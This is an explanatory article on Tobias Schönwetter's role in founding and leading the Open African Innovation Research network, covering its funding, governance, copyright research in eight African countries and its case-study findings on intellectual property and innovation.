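# Tobias Schönwetter and the Open African Innovation Research network (Open AIR)

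## What is Open AIR, and who runs and funds it?

The Open African Innovation Research network (Open AIR) is a group of researchers who study how the rules about knowledge help or hinder innovation in Africa. Six academic institutions anchor the network, five in Africa and one in Canada, and they connect roughly 150 experts in more than 20 African countries, Canada and elsewhere. Tobias Schönwetter, who publishes as "Schonwetter", is a law professor at the University of Cape Town and directs its Intellectual Property Unit, which is the network's Cape Town hub. He also sits on the network's Steering Committee, and its papers call him and at least one other person co-founders.

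*A Cross-Regional Research Partnership for Sustainable Development*, by two of Schönwetter's fellow committee members (Oguamanam and de Beer, 2017), traces the network to a project that began just before 2007. That project, African Copyright and Access to Knowledge (ACA2K), compared copyright law in eight African countries and its effect on access to teaching materials. Around 2011, the work expanded to other kinds of intellectual property and to researchers in 14 countries. The network formed closer ties with Canada in 2015.

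### Controlling knowledge and sharing it

Intellectual property (IP) means legal rights over creations and inventions, such as copyright, patents, trademarks and trade secrets. The owner of such a right can stop other people from using what it covers, or charge them for it. Knowledge governance is broader and includes all the formal and informal rules on who may use, share or control knowledge, from patent statutes to customs among craftspeople. Open collaborative innovation means developing new products or methods by sharing knowledge among people and organisations instead of keeping it exclusive.

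An electric car built in Uganda shows how sharing know-how can conflict with patenting inventions. Artisans in Kampala with no formal training made parts for the Kiira EV, a prototype from Makerere University. Dick Kawooya studied the collaboration for the network, and *Open Innovation in Africa*, a chapter Schönwetter co-wrote with de Beer, Armstrong and others, retells the case. Building the car depended on mechanics and university researchers sharing trade secrets, often under informal agreements enforced by social pressure rather than courts. But the university was under pressure to keep its inventions patentable, and patent offices normally refuse inventions that are already public. The university therefore required the artisans to sign nondisclosure agreements.

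Oguamanam and de Beer write that some see IP protection in such cases as a precondition for innovation and development, while others think it blocks the exchange of ideas that innovation comes from. They suspect that the truth lies between these views and varies by sector and place, and they complain that hardly anyone had tested either view in African settings. The network exists largely to do that testing, mostly through case studies.

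On its website Open AIR puts two overarching questions:

- How can open collaborative innovation help knowledge-based businesses grow and take up opportunities in the global economy?
- Which knowledge governance policies will best spread the social and economic benefits of innovation inclusively?

The first question is whether a firm that shares what it knows can still expand. The second is how the gains are distributed, since a firm may grow without its neighbours gaining much. Narrower questions under these include how an organisation can work around the drawbacks of existing IP law, and which kinds of intermediaries help knowledge move between registered companies and the informal economy. The University of Ottawa's *Open AIR* page lists a third overarching question, on how open collaborative innovation could help new technologies promote gender equality and youth employment. Open AIR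 added it after a midterm review of its research.

### The hubs and the Steering Committee

Open AIR's annual report for mid-2024 to mid-2025 lists the six hubs and the seven full members of the Steering Committee.

| City | Hub | Full Steering Committee members |
|---|---|---|
| Cairo | Access to Knowledge for Development Center, American University in Cairo | Nagla Rizk |
| Lagos/Abuja | Nigerian Institute of Advanced Legal Studies | None listed |
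| Nairobi | Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law, Strathmore University | Melissa Omino |
| Cape Town | Intellectual Property Unit, University of Cape Town | Caroline Ncube, Tobias Schönwetter |
| Johannesburg | Trilateral Research Chair in Transformative Innovation, University of Johannesburg | Erika Kraemer-Mbula |
| Ottawa | Centre for Law, Technology and Society, University of Ottawa | Jeremy de Beer, Chidi Oguamanam |

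Open AIR describes the committee as leading academics from its six hub institutions. Five of the seven full members work at African universities, but none represents the network's West African hub, in Nigeria. That hub was active in the same period and convened a seminar with Open AIR in Abuja on a new treaty about genetic resources and traditional knowledge. Oguamanam, who works in Ottawa, led the network's side of the event.

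A funder awards the network's grant to one university, and the Steering Committee guides the managers on how to spend the money and which research to prioritize. It also guides them on appointing junior researchers, aligning the hubs' ethics procedures, and monitoring and evaluating the network's work. Committee members carry out research, supervise students, and deal with governments and international bodies.

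Ottawa handles day-to-day management, and the University of Ottawa's *Unlocking AI's potential* calls it the "coordinating hub". The programme manager, Yvonne Ndelle, works there and leads project management and administration. Ndelle is also one of three *ex officio* members of the Steering Committee, who sit on it because of the posts they hold.

Some of the money, however, goes through other universities. The largest such grant pays for Regulation for Innovation Supporting SDGs, a project on how regulation could better serve the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Its funder, the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), names the University of Cape Town as the administrative centre. Schönwetter and de Beer direct the project with the support of the rest of the committee. A newer grant, for work on artificial intelligence and IP, went to the University of Pretoria, a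 project partner but not one of the six hubs. Chijioke Okorie of Pretoria leads that project, with Teshager Dagne of York University in Toronto as co-lead. Both belong to Open AIR's "participating research caucus", seven researchers outside the Steering Committee who add to the hubs' capacity. Five work at Canadian universities and two at South African ones.

The New and Emerging Researchers Group trains master's students, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers across the hubs. These fellows do original research under the supervision of committee members and other collaborators, and are often named as authors on the results. The group's leadership rotates, and its lead and deputy lead hold the other two *ex officio* seats. At the time of the annual report, they were Ghati Nyehita in Cape Town and Khadiga Hassan in Cairo. Open AIR counted 185 members and alumni in that report, compared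 with just over 90 on an earlier page of its website.

Queen Elizabeth Scholars, a Canadian scholarship programme, has helped support nearly 40 of these researchers since 2016. Its fellows must collect data outside a university. Seven new fellows joined in 2025, with placements in Senegal, Togo, Cameroon and Canada. Their projects include a study of how weak digital literacy affects women's access to justice in Togo.

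### The core grants

Four Canadian sources supply what the network calls its core funding. One is IDRC, a state corporation that Parliament set up in 1970 to help developing countries use science and technology. Another is the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council (SSHRC), the federal agency for research in those fields. The other two are the federal New Frontiers in Research Fund and the Rideau Hall Foundation. The Queen Elizabeth scholarships come through the foundation. Open AIR lists nine core grants in the 2024–25 report, shown here by size.

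| Funder | Purpose | Years | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSHRC | Partnership Grant for the network | 2015–24 | 2,499,999 |
| SSHRC | Partnership Grant: Canada–Africa Partnership on IP for Climate Action | 2025–32 | 2,497,550 |
| IDRC | Regulation for Innovation Supporting SDGs | 2023–26 | 1,918,700 |
| IDRC | Catalysing AI's Potential in Africa through IP Innovation | 2025–28 | 744,300 |
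| New Frontiers in Research Fund | Knowledge governance strategies for inclusive and sustainable African innovation | 2023–25 | 500,000 |
| Rideau Hall Foundation | Queen Elizabeth scholarships, West Africa | 2021–25 | 293,225 |
| IDRC | Signposting to Future Scenarios, a review of the network's 2013 forecasts | 2024 | 64,500 |
| SSHRC | Impact Award | 2023–24 | 50,000 |
| SSHRC | First-stage grant to prepare the climate partnership | 2024 | 20,000 |
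| **Total** | | | **8,588,274** |

The total of about CAD 8.59 million covers the grants relevant to one reporting period, which run from 2015 to 2032. It is not a yearly budget, and it excludes earlier funding, so it is not a lifetime sum either. When the University of Ottawa announced the network's first phase, a three-year project based at Cape Town, it put the funding at about 20 million rand, or USD 2.75 million, from IDRC and Germany's development ministry. Open AIR also thanks many past supporters, including the Open Society Foundations and South Africa's Department of Science and Technology.

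The table also excludes co-funding. From 2022 to 2025, Open AIR took part through its Cape Town hub in a European Union project on African and European makerspaces (shared workshops for building and repairing things). It also joined a digital skills project funded by the Gates Foundation and run by a centre at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg.

### An African agenda on Canadian money

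Every core grant in the table is Canadian, and three federal bodies supply about 97 per cent of the total. This is awkward for a network that wants African perspectives to carry more weight in the making of IP rules. Northern funding of African research has drawn criticism in general, though the two critics cited here were not talking about Open AIR. Lyn Horn, who directs the office of research integrity at Schönwetter's own university, told a webinar in May 2024 that people in northern funding agencies write the calls for proposals. Teams then form in response, she said, and researchers from the global South join only because the call requires it (SciDev.Net, *African research 'stifled by unequal partnerships'*, 2024). Julia Falkerby, quoted in the Nordic Africa Institute's *Decolonising research partnerships* (2026), says that old imbalances persist where African researchers do not formulate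 the problems or design the objectives.

*Quality of Openness*, Reilly and McMahon's (2015) evaluation of an IDRC programme, found that IDRC had "contributed heavily to shaping the agenda around open development", the idea that openly networked ways of working can bring social and economic change. It counts ACA2K among the early projects that laid the groundwork. Open AIR used the funder's phrase in its founding research question. Its 2011 call for case studies asked how IP systems could serve innovation and creativity "for open development in Africa". This is far from proof that IDRC dictated the agenda, since the researchers may have applied to IDRC because they already agreed with it. Oguamanam and de Beer present the agreement as a strength, writing that funders and host institutions alike accept that both too much and too little IP protection do harm. But a funder that shares a network's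 starting assumptions is less likely to pay for work that challenges them.

Funding rules partly determine who leads the network. Under the terms of SSHRC's *Partnership Grants* for the February 2026 competition, the applicant must be an eligible Canadian institution, the project director must be affiliated with it, and only a Canadian institution can administer the money. Academics at foreign universities may be co-directors, and partner organisations may provide intellectual leadership. Grants are capped at CAD 2.5 million, and both of the network's Partnership Grants are close to that limit. A Canadian university therefore has to hold the largest grants, whatever the partners prefer. De Beer and Oguamanam, both of Ottawa, direct the new climate project, while Schönwetter, Ncube and others in Africa take part as investigators.

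Decentralisation has some substance here because IDRC can fund African universities directly. The Cape Town and Pretoria grants come to about CAD 2.66 million, or 31 per cent of the table's total. A university that administers a grant holds the budget, answers to the funder, and develops staff who know how to manage grants. Oguamanam and de Beer identified grant management as a weakness in 2017, because the network's several funders demanded complex accounting and African institutions differed widely in their capacity to manage large grants. Open AIR says that Pretoria's role spreads the network's institutional functions more widely.

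Moving the administration leaves the choice of broad theme with the funders. The Pretoria grant belongs to a programme on AI for development that IDRC runs with the British foreign ministry, so its broad subject was set before the researchers wrote their proposal. They could choose their own questions within that subject, and they chose ones about African law, community data and local business.

The arrangement also makes African administration depend on one funder's budget. Canada's federal budget of November 2025 cut IDRC's funding by CAD 11.4 million for the year from April 2026, and the cut will rise to CAD 23.5 million a year after five years (Lethbridge Herald, 2025). The larger figure is nearly 15 per cent of the CAD 159.4 million that Parliament had allocated for 2025–26. Research granting agencies lost only two per cent, according to University Affairs' *Federal science cuts may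 have ripple effect on universities*. Only two of the nine core grants run past 2026. Pretoria's is worth CAD 744,300 and ends in 2028, while Ottawa's climate grant is more than three times as large and lasts until 2032. Without new money, the share of grant money that African universities administer will shrink when the Cape Town grant ends.

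## What part did Schönwetter play in founding and leading the network?

The Cape Town grant is at least the third IDRC grant that Schönwetter has led or co-led for Open AIR. When the network started in 2011, he and de Beer were its two principal investigators, the researchers who answer to a funder for a project. Both had also been principal investigators of ACA2K, the copyright project that came before Open AIR.

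### From Hamburg to Cape Town

Schönwetter took his first law degree in Hamburg and practised in Germany before completing a master's degree and a doctorate at the University of Cape Town. His master's thesis (2005) was about what digitisation and the internet meant for "fair use" of copyright works in South Africa. His doctoral thesis (2009), *Safeguarding a fair copyright balance*, was about the balance between copyright owners and users from a developing country's perspective.

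Schönwetter was already working on copyright in education. His University of Cape Town staff profile lists guidance he wrote in 2005 and 2007 for the Commonwealth of Learning, an intergovernmental body that promotes distance education. By August 2009 he was a postdoctoral fellow in the university's Intellectual Property Research Unit and a legal adviser to Chetty Law, a technology law firm in Johannesburg. He was also the South African legal lead, and later the regional coordinator for Africa, for Creative Commons, which publishes standard licences that authors can use to let others copy and reuse their work. He therefore came to the subject with a known preference for wider access.

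He also worked as a senior manager for technology and innovation law at the accounting and consulting firm PwC South Africa. By September 2013 he was director of the IP Unit, which Julian Kinderlerer had founded. He is now an associate professor and the founding director of the iNtaka Centre for Law and Technology, also in the Cape Town law faculty. In 2018 he became an associate member of the Ottawa centre that serves as Open AIR's Canadian hub, and in 2019 he joined the South African science department's Open Science Advisory Board.

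### Copyright and textbooks in eight countries

ACA2K started in October 2007 with nearly 30 researchers from law, economics and the information sciences. IDRC and the Shuttleworth Foundation of South Africa supported it, and the LINK Centre at the University of the Witwatersrand managed it. The researchers studied Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda, which differ in language, wealth and legal tradition.

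The researchers asked how far copyright was achieving its aim of giving people access to knowledge. *Copyright and Education* (Schonwetter, de Beer and colleagues, 2010) set out the hypotheses that the "copyright environments" of the eight countries were not maximising access to learning materials, and that these environments could be changed to increase access. A copyright environment meant the law together with policies, court decisions and everyday practice, so the national teams analysed statutes and cases, then interviewed officials, educators, librarians, publishers and others about what happened in practice.

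The legal work depended on the room for exceptions in international copyright law. The Berne Convention and TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on IP, require countries to give authors a minimum of protection but allow exceptions, such as copying for teaching, that pass a three-step test. An exception must apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. A government that wants cheaper access to textbooks therefore has considerable room to act without breaking a treaty.

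The eight governments had used little of this freedom. All of them met the international minimum and many exceeded it, although Mozambique, Senegal and Uganda were least-developed countries that did not yet have to comply with TRIPS. The usual minimum term of copyright was the author's life plus 50 years. Ghana, Morocco, Mozambique and Senegal had extended it to 70 years after death, but only Morocco was required to do so by treaty, under its free trade agreement with the United States. Only Uganda had an exception specifically for disabled people, which allowed adaptation into Braille or sign language. None of the eight countries had a clear law on whether libraries could digitise their collections.

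Uganda's statute also showed why the researchers could not compare laws by their wording alone. It used the American term "fair use", which in the United States covers any unlicensed use that a court judges fair. But Uganda's provision appeared to permit only the uses it listed, and each of those also had to pass a fairness test. Kenya and South Africa had "fair dealing", which permits unlicensed use for stated purposes such as research or criticism. Researchers in both countries thought those provisions too vague to rely on, particularly because courts had rarely interpreted them.

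The interviews suggested that many people who knew about copyright could not afford to comply with it, and that large numbers copied learning materials illegally, knowingly or not. This complicates the project's argument, because if students photocopy textbooks anyway, copyright may do less to keep books from them than to make their ordinary behaviour unlawful. Schönwetter and colleagues concluded that without reform "equitable and non-infringing access" would remain out of reach, which is a narrower claim than that copyright stops people from reading.

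ACA2K confirmed both hypotheses, but they were easy to confirm. Hardly any copyright law maximises access, because exclusive rights restrict some access to give people an incentive to write and publish, and a legislature can change any statute. The comparison of laws is more useful because it identified specific exceptions that countries could adopt but had not. The project did not measure how many learners went without a book because of copyright rather than price or poor distribution. The researchers acknowledged that copyright was only one of many influences on access.

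### The South African study

Schönwetter wrote the South African study with Caroline Ncube, now his colleague on the Steering Committee, and Pria Chetty, who founded Chetty Law. Between May and October 2008, they reviewed laws and policies, then held interviews, and then used case studies for matters the interviews had not settled. They spoke to officials in two government departments, staff at the University of Cape Town who dealt with copyright, and associations of publishers and non-fiction authors. The University of Cape Town was their only source of university evidence, and it also employed two of the three researchers.

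Publishers wanted stricter copyright protection and libraries wanted less, but Schonwetter, Ncube and Chetty (2009), in *ACA2K Executive Policy Brief*, reported no bitter dispute between them. Both copyright owners and users thought the fair dealing provisions were too vague. Universities were fairly uncritical of the law and mostly worried about how to apply it. The team suggested that this was because every university has both copyright owners and users on its staff.

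One of their main concerns was a conflict between two statutes. South Africa's Copyright Act allowed some copying without permission, but the Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 arguably made it a crime to break a digital lock even to make a legal copy. A publisher could therefore remove a user's rights by adding a lock to the file. The team recommended making the Copyright Act's exceptions a defence to claims under the 2002 Act.

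They also advised Parliament to keep the 50-year term, to allow conversion of learning materials into Braille or audio, and to permit use of "orphan works", whose owners nobody can identify or find. They proposed a detailed list of general exceptions, backed by an American-style fair use clause. Teachers and librarians could check the list to see what they were allowed to do, while the clause would cover uses that new technology made possible before Parliament could respond. Schönwetter kept working on this reform, and his profile lists IP Unit submissions on the Copyright Amendment Bill in 2015 and 2017.

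*Access to Knowledge in Africa* (Armstrong, de Beer and colleagues, 2010) presented the results of all eight studies. Schönwetter edited the book with Chris Armstrong, de Beer, Dick Kawooya and Achal Prabhala. According to his profile, he worked on the introduction, the South African chapter and the conclusions. By then he, de Beer and Prabhala were ACA2K's principal investigators, while Kawooya was lead researcher and Armstrong research manager. Schönwetter is described in a biography on the website of a German bookseller, Schweitzer Online, as the project's lead researcher for South Africa and a research consultant, so he may have joined as a national researcher and become a principal investigator later.

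### From copyright to innovation

Open AIR began before ACA2K had ended. De Beer, Armstrong and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Innovation & Intellectual Property* that Open AIR was "conceived in 2009, established in 2010 and launched in 2011", and that its core experts came from ACA2K. Schönwetter edited the book with de Beer, Armstrong and Oguamanam.

ACA2K's results gave the researchers a reason to look beyond copyright. Kawooya (2011) concluded in *Access to Knowledge in Africa*, an article for the World Intellectual Property Organization's magazine, that most African copyright laws had little basis in the realities of African societies and that lawmakers had drafted them without enough evidence. The same might be true of laws on patents, trademarks and trade secrets. To find out, researchers would have to study inventors and small firms as well as schools and libraries.

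De Beer and colleagues wrote that the project's funders, IDRC and Germany's development ministry (BMZ), had "provided a framework" for its objectives. IDRC's money came from an initiative on how innovation, networked collaboration and openness affect one another. BMZ's support came through GIZ, the German agency for international cooperation, as part of Train for Trade, a programme to strengthen private business in southern Africa. Case studies of coffee, leather goods and car parts suited that programme much better than a second study of textbooks would have, so German support probably reinforced the turn towards business.

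IDRC recorded its grant as project 106223, "African Innovation Research on Intellectual Property's Role in Open Development". The IP Unit was the administrative hub and headquarters. Project manager Nan Warner and administrator Phyllis Webb ran operations there, with management support from Schönwetter and de Beer. All nine of the first research fellows spent time at the unit, including those from Cameroon, Ethiopia, Uganda and Tanzania.

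Schönwetter and de Beer also sat on the first Steering Committee, with Warner, Oguamanam, Nagla Rizk and Sisule Musungu of IQsensato in Nairobi. The other two members, Khaled Fourati and Balthas Seibold, worked for IDRC and GIZ, so the funders were directly involved in strategy as well as in setting the framework. Neither funder has a seat on the committee today.

Cape Town's position changed in 2015, when SSHRC's first large grant went to Ottawa. According to Open AIR's *Annual Report 2016* (2018), Cape Town and the American University in Cairo administered new IDRC money, while Ottawa administered SSHRC's. The network had one programme manager in Cape Town and another in Ottawa. The report called Schönwetter "Open AIR Principal Investigator" in describing how Cape Town agreed its rules for managing and reporting on the money.

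Much of this work was administrative. Open AIR was handling what amounted to three grants in about a dozen currencies, with exchange rates that kept changing. New Nigerian rules on state funds made it difficult to send money to the hub in Lagos, so the network had to negotiate with its funders and Canadian diplomats over how to do so legally. Managers were also trying to sign research contracts with institutions instead of individuals, so that the work would continue if a researcher left.

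### Who founded it, and who leads it?

Schönwetter, his colleagues and their universities have described the leadership in different ways:

- His staff profile at the University of Cape Town has him leading several projects, "including the Open African Innovation Research network".
- The author note in Rizk and Schonwetter's *Governance of Data and Data-driven Technology* (2024), an Open AIR working paper, calls him "a co-founder and co-lead".
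- De Beer refers to the network "which I co-lead" on his web page about *Innovation and Intellectual Property*.
- Ottawa's law faculty, in the University of Ottawa's *Fostering Cross-cultural Understanding in Research Training*, dates the partnership to 2006 and names de Beer and Oguamanam as its leaders.
- The Centre for Law, Technology and Society, in a University of Ottawa announcement of new scholarships, credits the same two professors with having "pioneered" the network.

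Each university promotes its own staff, and neither of these two Ottawa pages mentions Schönwetter. Still, most of the descriptions are compatible. The Cape Town profile does not describe Schönwetter as the only leader, and the law faculty gives 2006 as the founding date without calling de Beer and Oguamanam the founders. The word "pioneered" is harder to reconcile with the other accounts, because it credits two people with starting something that Schönwetter also helped to start.

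The University of Ottawa's own announcement of the original project, *Prof. de Beer Leads New Project on Intellectual Property and Open Development*, supports Schönwetter. Its headline mentions only de Beer, but its first sentence calls de Beer co-principal investigator "with Tobias Schonwetter". It describes Oguamanam as a researcher and a member of the steering committee. The acknowledgements of the 2014 book also name Schönwetter and de Beer as co-principal investigators. They are better evidence than Schönwetter's author note because all four editors signed them, including de Beer and Oguamanam, who have their own claims to leadership.

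The 2006 date is also hard to defend as a formal beginning. ACA2K did not start until October 2007, so anything earlier must have been preparation for it. Counting from ACA2K would also add Prabhala, Kawooya and Armstrong to the founders, though none of them appears in Ottawa's account. It would not clearly support Oguamanam's place among them, because his biography in the 2014 book does not mention ACA2K, while the other three editors all list the project's 2010 book. Schönwetter's claim to be a co-founder is strongest if the network began between 2009 and 2011, the dates its editors gave.

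Schönwetter and de Beer were jointly responsible for the project once it was funded, and Schönwetter's university was its headquarters. His position as a principal investigator does not prove that he had the original idea, and it remains unclear who first proposed the network in 2009 or who drafted the application to IDRC.

Ottawa's description fits some of the later work better than it fits the launch. In practice, leadership of Open AIR is divided by grant. De Beer and Oguamanam are co-principal investigators of the network's project on biomedical innovation and direct the new climate partnership. De Beer also co-directs the Cape Town grant with Schönwetter, so he has a leading role in more of the current projects than anyone else.

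### Regulation for Innovation

The clearest recent example of Schönwetter's leadership is the Regulation for Innovation project, which runs from 2023 to 2026 and is funded by the Cape Town grant. It grew out of a study Open AIR did for IDRC in 2021–22 to identify what research was needed on the subject. The University of Ottawa called de Beer and Schönwetter the grant's "co-leads" when it announced the award.

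The project starts from the observation that a useful invention may not reach people if the rules around it are poor. Its main example is Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed quickly but lower-income countries struggled to get. Overly strict IP or data laws may stop people from sharing knowledge, and weak competition law may let a few global companies dominate a market. The researchers also count informal norms and community practices as regulation, just as ACA2K had counted everyday copying as part of the copyright environment.

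Open AIR states three aims for the project. It wants Africans to have more say in making the rules that affect innovation, and it wants African governments to make better use of the flexibility in international IP law. It also wants to spread open, collaborative ways of innovating that can work even where the rules are unhelpful. The second aim continues ACA2K's argument about unused copyright exceptions.

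The research covers three areas:

- **Health:** how IP, licensing and competition policy affect access to medicines and vaccines, and what regulators should do before another pandemic.
- **Digital governance:** how rules on data and cross-border trade affect who can take part in the digital economy.
- **Sustainable and inclusive economies:** how regulation could encourage low-carbon technology under the African Continental Free Trade Area, an agreement to open up trade across the continent.

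Trade is a particular focus because members of the free trade area are still working out its detailed rules, including those on IP. Researchers may have more influence now than after governments settle the text. In a 2019 book chapter, Schönwetter, Ncube, de Beer and Oguamanam had already proposed principles for the area's treatment of IP. Ncube now sits on one of the area's advisory councils.

The team compares laws across countries, reviews policies and does fieldwork. It also holds workshops where researchers, officials and businesspeople work on a problem together. The team hopes that officials will correct impractical proposals early and be more willing to use results they helped to produce. But researchers who want officials to keep attending may find it harder to criticise them.

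Open AIR's listed outputs to mid-2025 are mostly legal studies, briefing papers, talks and events. Schönwetter's paper with Rizk on governing data draws on the 2021–22 study. Ncube published an article on food security and plant variety protection in the free trade area. The Queen Elizabeth fellows who joined in 2025 also contribute to the project, on topics including patent pools for vaccines and a course on IP and AI for Cameroonian policymakers. In a patent pool, several owners license their patents together, so a manufacturer doesn't have to negotiate with each of them.

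It is hard to tell what the grant paid for because Open AIR lists the outputs of three core projects together and includes work by affiliated researchers that other funders supported. It reports one effect on legislation, saying that research on gig work and women's informal digital businesses influenced Egypt's Labour Law of 2025. But it presents that research as the work of Rizk's centre in Cairo, not as a result of the Cape Town grant. The project was meant to improve regulation, so publications and meetings are only intermediate results, and changes in law often take longer than four years.

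### The agreement with ARIPO

The African Regional Intellectual Property Organisation (ARIPO) is an intergovernmental body based in Harare, with 20 member states in English- and Portuguese-speaking Africa. Schönwetter's IP Unit has a memorandum of understanding with it. Such a memorandum usually records an intention to cooperate and does not bind either side to particular results. Open AIR counts it among its links with ARIPO, though the agreement is with the unit and not the network as a whole.

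ARIPO is useful to the network because it helps set IP norms for many countries at once. Schönwetter has published a study of how ARIPO's member states deal with unfair competition (dishonest business practices such as passing off one's goods as a rival's). Chijioke Okorie, who leads the network's AI project in Pretoria, has studied how ARIPO registers industrial designs, which protect the appearance of products.

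A larger study returned to the subject of ACA2K. According to Open AIR's *Annual Reports* page, Kawooya and Schönwetter were the principal investigators. The study covered copyright exceptions in ARIPO's member states, the rules under which libraries, archives and museums may preserve material digitally, and competition among the organisations that collect royalties for copyright owners. Kawooya wrote up the results in 2025 with Okorie, Desmond Oriakhogba and Anthony Kakooza, and Schönwetter is not a listed author. Fifteen years earlier, ACA2K, in which Kawooya and Schönwetter were also leading researchers, had found the law on digitising library collections unclear in all eight of its countries.

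## What did the network find about intellectual property and innovation in Africa?

Open AIR published its first large set of findings in 2014 in *Innovation & Intellectual Property*, which Schönwetter co-edited. The book's 13 case studies centre on Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Schönwetter wrote none of them, but he helped frame the questions in the opening chapter, written with de Beer and Oguamanam, and draw general conclusions in the closing chapter, written with his three fellow editors.

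In the opening chapter, De Beer and colleagues ask why African countries appear to innovate so little in international comparisons. They suggest that the usual measures may undervalue what Africans do, and that unsuitable IP laws may hold innovation back. Officials often count patents, which leaves out a mechanic who works out how to rebuild a scarce car part. The two problems are connected, because a government worried about its patent count may pass laws to raise it, whether or not they help anyone to invent.

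The chapter assumes that IP already helps innovation in some African settings and could help more. The researchers therefore looked for ways to improve IP systems and did not test whether countries innovate more under strong or weak protection.

Researchers proposed their own topics in response to an open call, which left gaps. The book has no case study from a French-speaking country and little on medicines or plant breeding. Most researchers combined legal analysis with interviews or focus groups. Only two studies, on Egyptian independent music and on public researchers in Botswana, used survey statistics.

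### Car mechanics in Kampala

The story about Uganda's electric car comes from Dick Kawooya's study, which centred on Gatsby Garage, a workshop run by Makerere University's engineering college. Students did internships there, and mechanics from the informal economy took on some of the work. Kawooya wanted to know how ideas moved between the university and the informal workshops, and whether IP helped or hindered this.

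He used social network analysis, which maps who works with whom. He started with the garage's manager, then spoke to artisans the manager dealt with and some of those artisans' own contacts. He held 11 in-depth interviews with artisans, university researchers and a government official. The manager insisted on introducing him to the artisans, and their first interviews usually took place in the manager's car.

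Most owners of used cars could not afford official replacement parts, so the artisans repaired old parts or made new ones. Nearly all of Kawooya's interviewees had learned their skills as apprentices to friends or relatives. One said he trained young relatives because they might otherwise become a burden or turn to crime, though apprentices were also cheap labour. The artisans shared what they knew with few restrictions, and IP came up only when the university or another formal organisation raised it. The artisans sometimes resisted ideas from the university, and the manager said some dismissed them as belonging to the "book people".

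Kawooya found his artisans through one man's contacts, so he probably met more of those who liked working with the university than a random sample would have included. The interviews also do not show why the artisans lacked interest in IP. In the closing chapter, the editors suggest two possible reasons when discussing utility models, which are weaker than patents and easier to get. The artisans may not have known about the benefits, or such rights may be of little use in informal trades.

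### Patents on public research in South Africa

In 2008, South Africa passed a law on IP from publicly financed research, and the regulations took effect in 2010. Under the law, a university owns the inventions its staff make with public money and must normally protect them in South Africa and abroad. If it prefers not to, it must explain why to a national office, which can take over the rights. Inventors receive at least 20 per cent of the first million rand an invention earns and at least 30 per cent of net revenue after that. The state can license an invention to someone else if the university fails to commercialise it. Research falls outside the law if a private funder pays its full cost.

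South Africa modelled its law on the United States' Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which allows universities to patent publicly funded inventions, but went further by making protection the default.

Ncube, Abrahams and Akinsanmi studied how the law was working in health and engineering research at the University of Cape Town and the University of the Witwatersrand (Wits). They analysed the legislation, read the universities' research reports for 2010 and 2011, and interviewed five inventors with strong publication records and four people who managed research and IP. Caroline Ncube worked at Cape Town and Lucienne Abrahams at Wits, so both were studying their own employers.

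One worry was that the law would delay publication, because inventors can lose the right to a patent if they describe the invention in a journal before applying for it. Most interviewees thought they could manage this by quickly filing a provisional application and then publishing. Pharmacy researchers at Wits had filed 25 patents by 2010 and still published about 15 articles a year.

Other problems were harder to avoid. An interviewee at Cape Town said that researchers now reported every idea, including borderline ones, so the IP office had more to screen. The university had also lost a little research for industry because companies found the full cost expensive. Managers at Wits estimated that patenting one invention internationally cost about a million rand, and described "a cupboard full of patents" that had yet to reach the market. Cape Town earned 3.9 million rand from IP in 2010, when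 its total research income was 760.5 million.

Ncube and her co-authors concluded both universities were adapting fairly well. They thought the law could do some good if academics also kept publishing and sharing their work openly, but feared universities would patent indiscriminately if they merely tried to comply. Nine interviews held soon after the rules took effect cannot show whether the law increased or reduced the number of useful inventions.

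*Open Innovation in Africa*, by de Beer and colleagues, including Schönwetter, later described the evidence in stronger terms, calling policies that blindly encourage more patenting of public research "largely misguided". It also drew on Wondwossen Belete's study of Ethiopia, where universities produced little research that industry could use, a problem that stronger ownership rights would not have solved. But the Ethiopian evidence is a weaker argument against copying Bayh-Dole in South Africa, where Ncube's team had found universities with many inventions to protect.

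### Sharing within limits

The book's general conclusion, as de Beer and colleagues put it in the abstract, is that innovators in varied African settings value collaboration and openness. IP should therefore balance the protection of ideas with the sharing of knowledge. The editors do not recommend complete openness, and several of the groups in the book shared knowledge among members while keeping it from outsiders:

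- **Traditional healers in Bushbuckridge, South Africa,** pooled their medical knowledge under a written community protocol that controlled who could use it.
- **Leather and textile makers in Nigeria** wanted to share designs within their unions and associations but to stop non-members from copying them.
- **Academic authors in Kenya** liked the idea of free online publishing but wanted to keep control over commercial use of their work.

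These examples support one of the editors' main points, that protection can make people more willing to share. A healer may speak more freely to other healers if a drug company cannot simply take the recipe.

In the closing chapter, Schönwetter and his fellow editors advise African policymakers to avoid mistakes, since "having no IP policy may be better than entrenching the wrong IP policy". They also recommend paying more attention to trade secrets, regional branding and other tools that small producers might use, and planning for the future instead of the past.

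The case studies document inventive work that patent counts miss, which is good reason to doubt that the counts measure African innovation. They are weaker evidence that balanced IP rules produce more innovation, because none of the detailed cases compares similar firms or places under different rules. The call for proposals focused on "open development", which probably attracted researchers who already favoured openness. Some African inventors also need conventional patents. The Wits pharmacists were developing treatments for diseases found worldwide, and considered patents in the United States, Europe and Japan essential.

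### Pouris's criticism

Anastassios Pouris of the University of Pretoria reviewed the book in *Intellectual property rights in Africa* (2015), published in the *South African Journal of Science*, and called it a valuable contribution to a neglected field. But he noted that the researchers had mainly questioned African experts and practitioners, and argued that a broader view would have helped.

Pouris's main example was foreign pressure. From the 1980s, the United States used the "Special 301" provision of its trade law to threaten sanctions against developing countries with weak IP protection. Pouris wrote that outside forces impose IP laws on Africa in the same way. If he is right, the advice to wait for good evidence before adopting an IP policy is hard to follow, because refusing a trading partner's demands may lead to sanctions. The book's opening chapter describes political and economic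 pressure on developing countries after the TRIPS agreement of 1994, and its closing chapter says that foreign interests often drive new African policies. But the recommendations do not explain how a government should respond to a threat of sanctions.

Pouris also wanted African countries to stop granting patents without checking whether the inventions are new, useful and not obvious. Without these checks, foreign companies can gain exclusive rights to inventions that do not meet these standards. The book contains strong evidence for this view from Ikechi Mgbeoji, who surveyed patent specialists in 44 African countries and found that most patent offices could neither examine applications properly nor make patent information available to the public.

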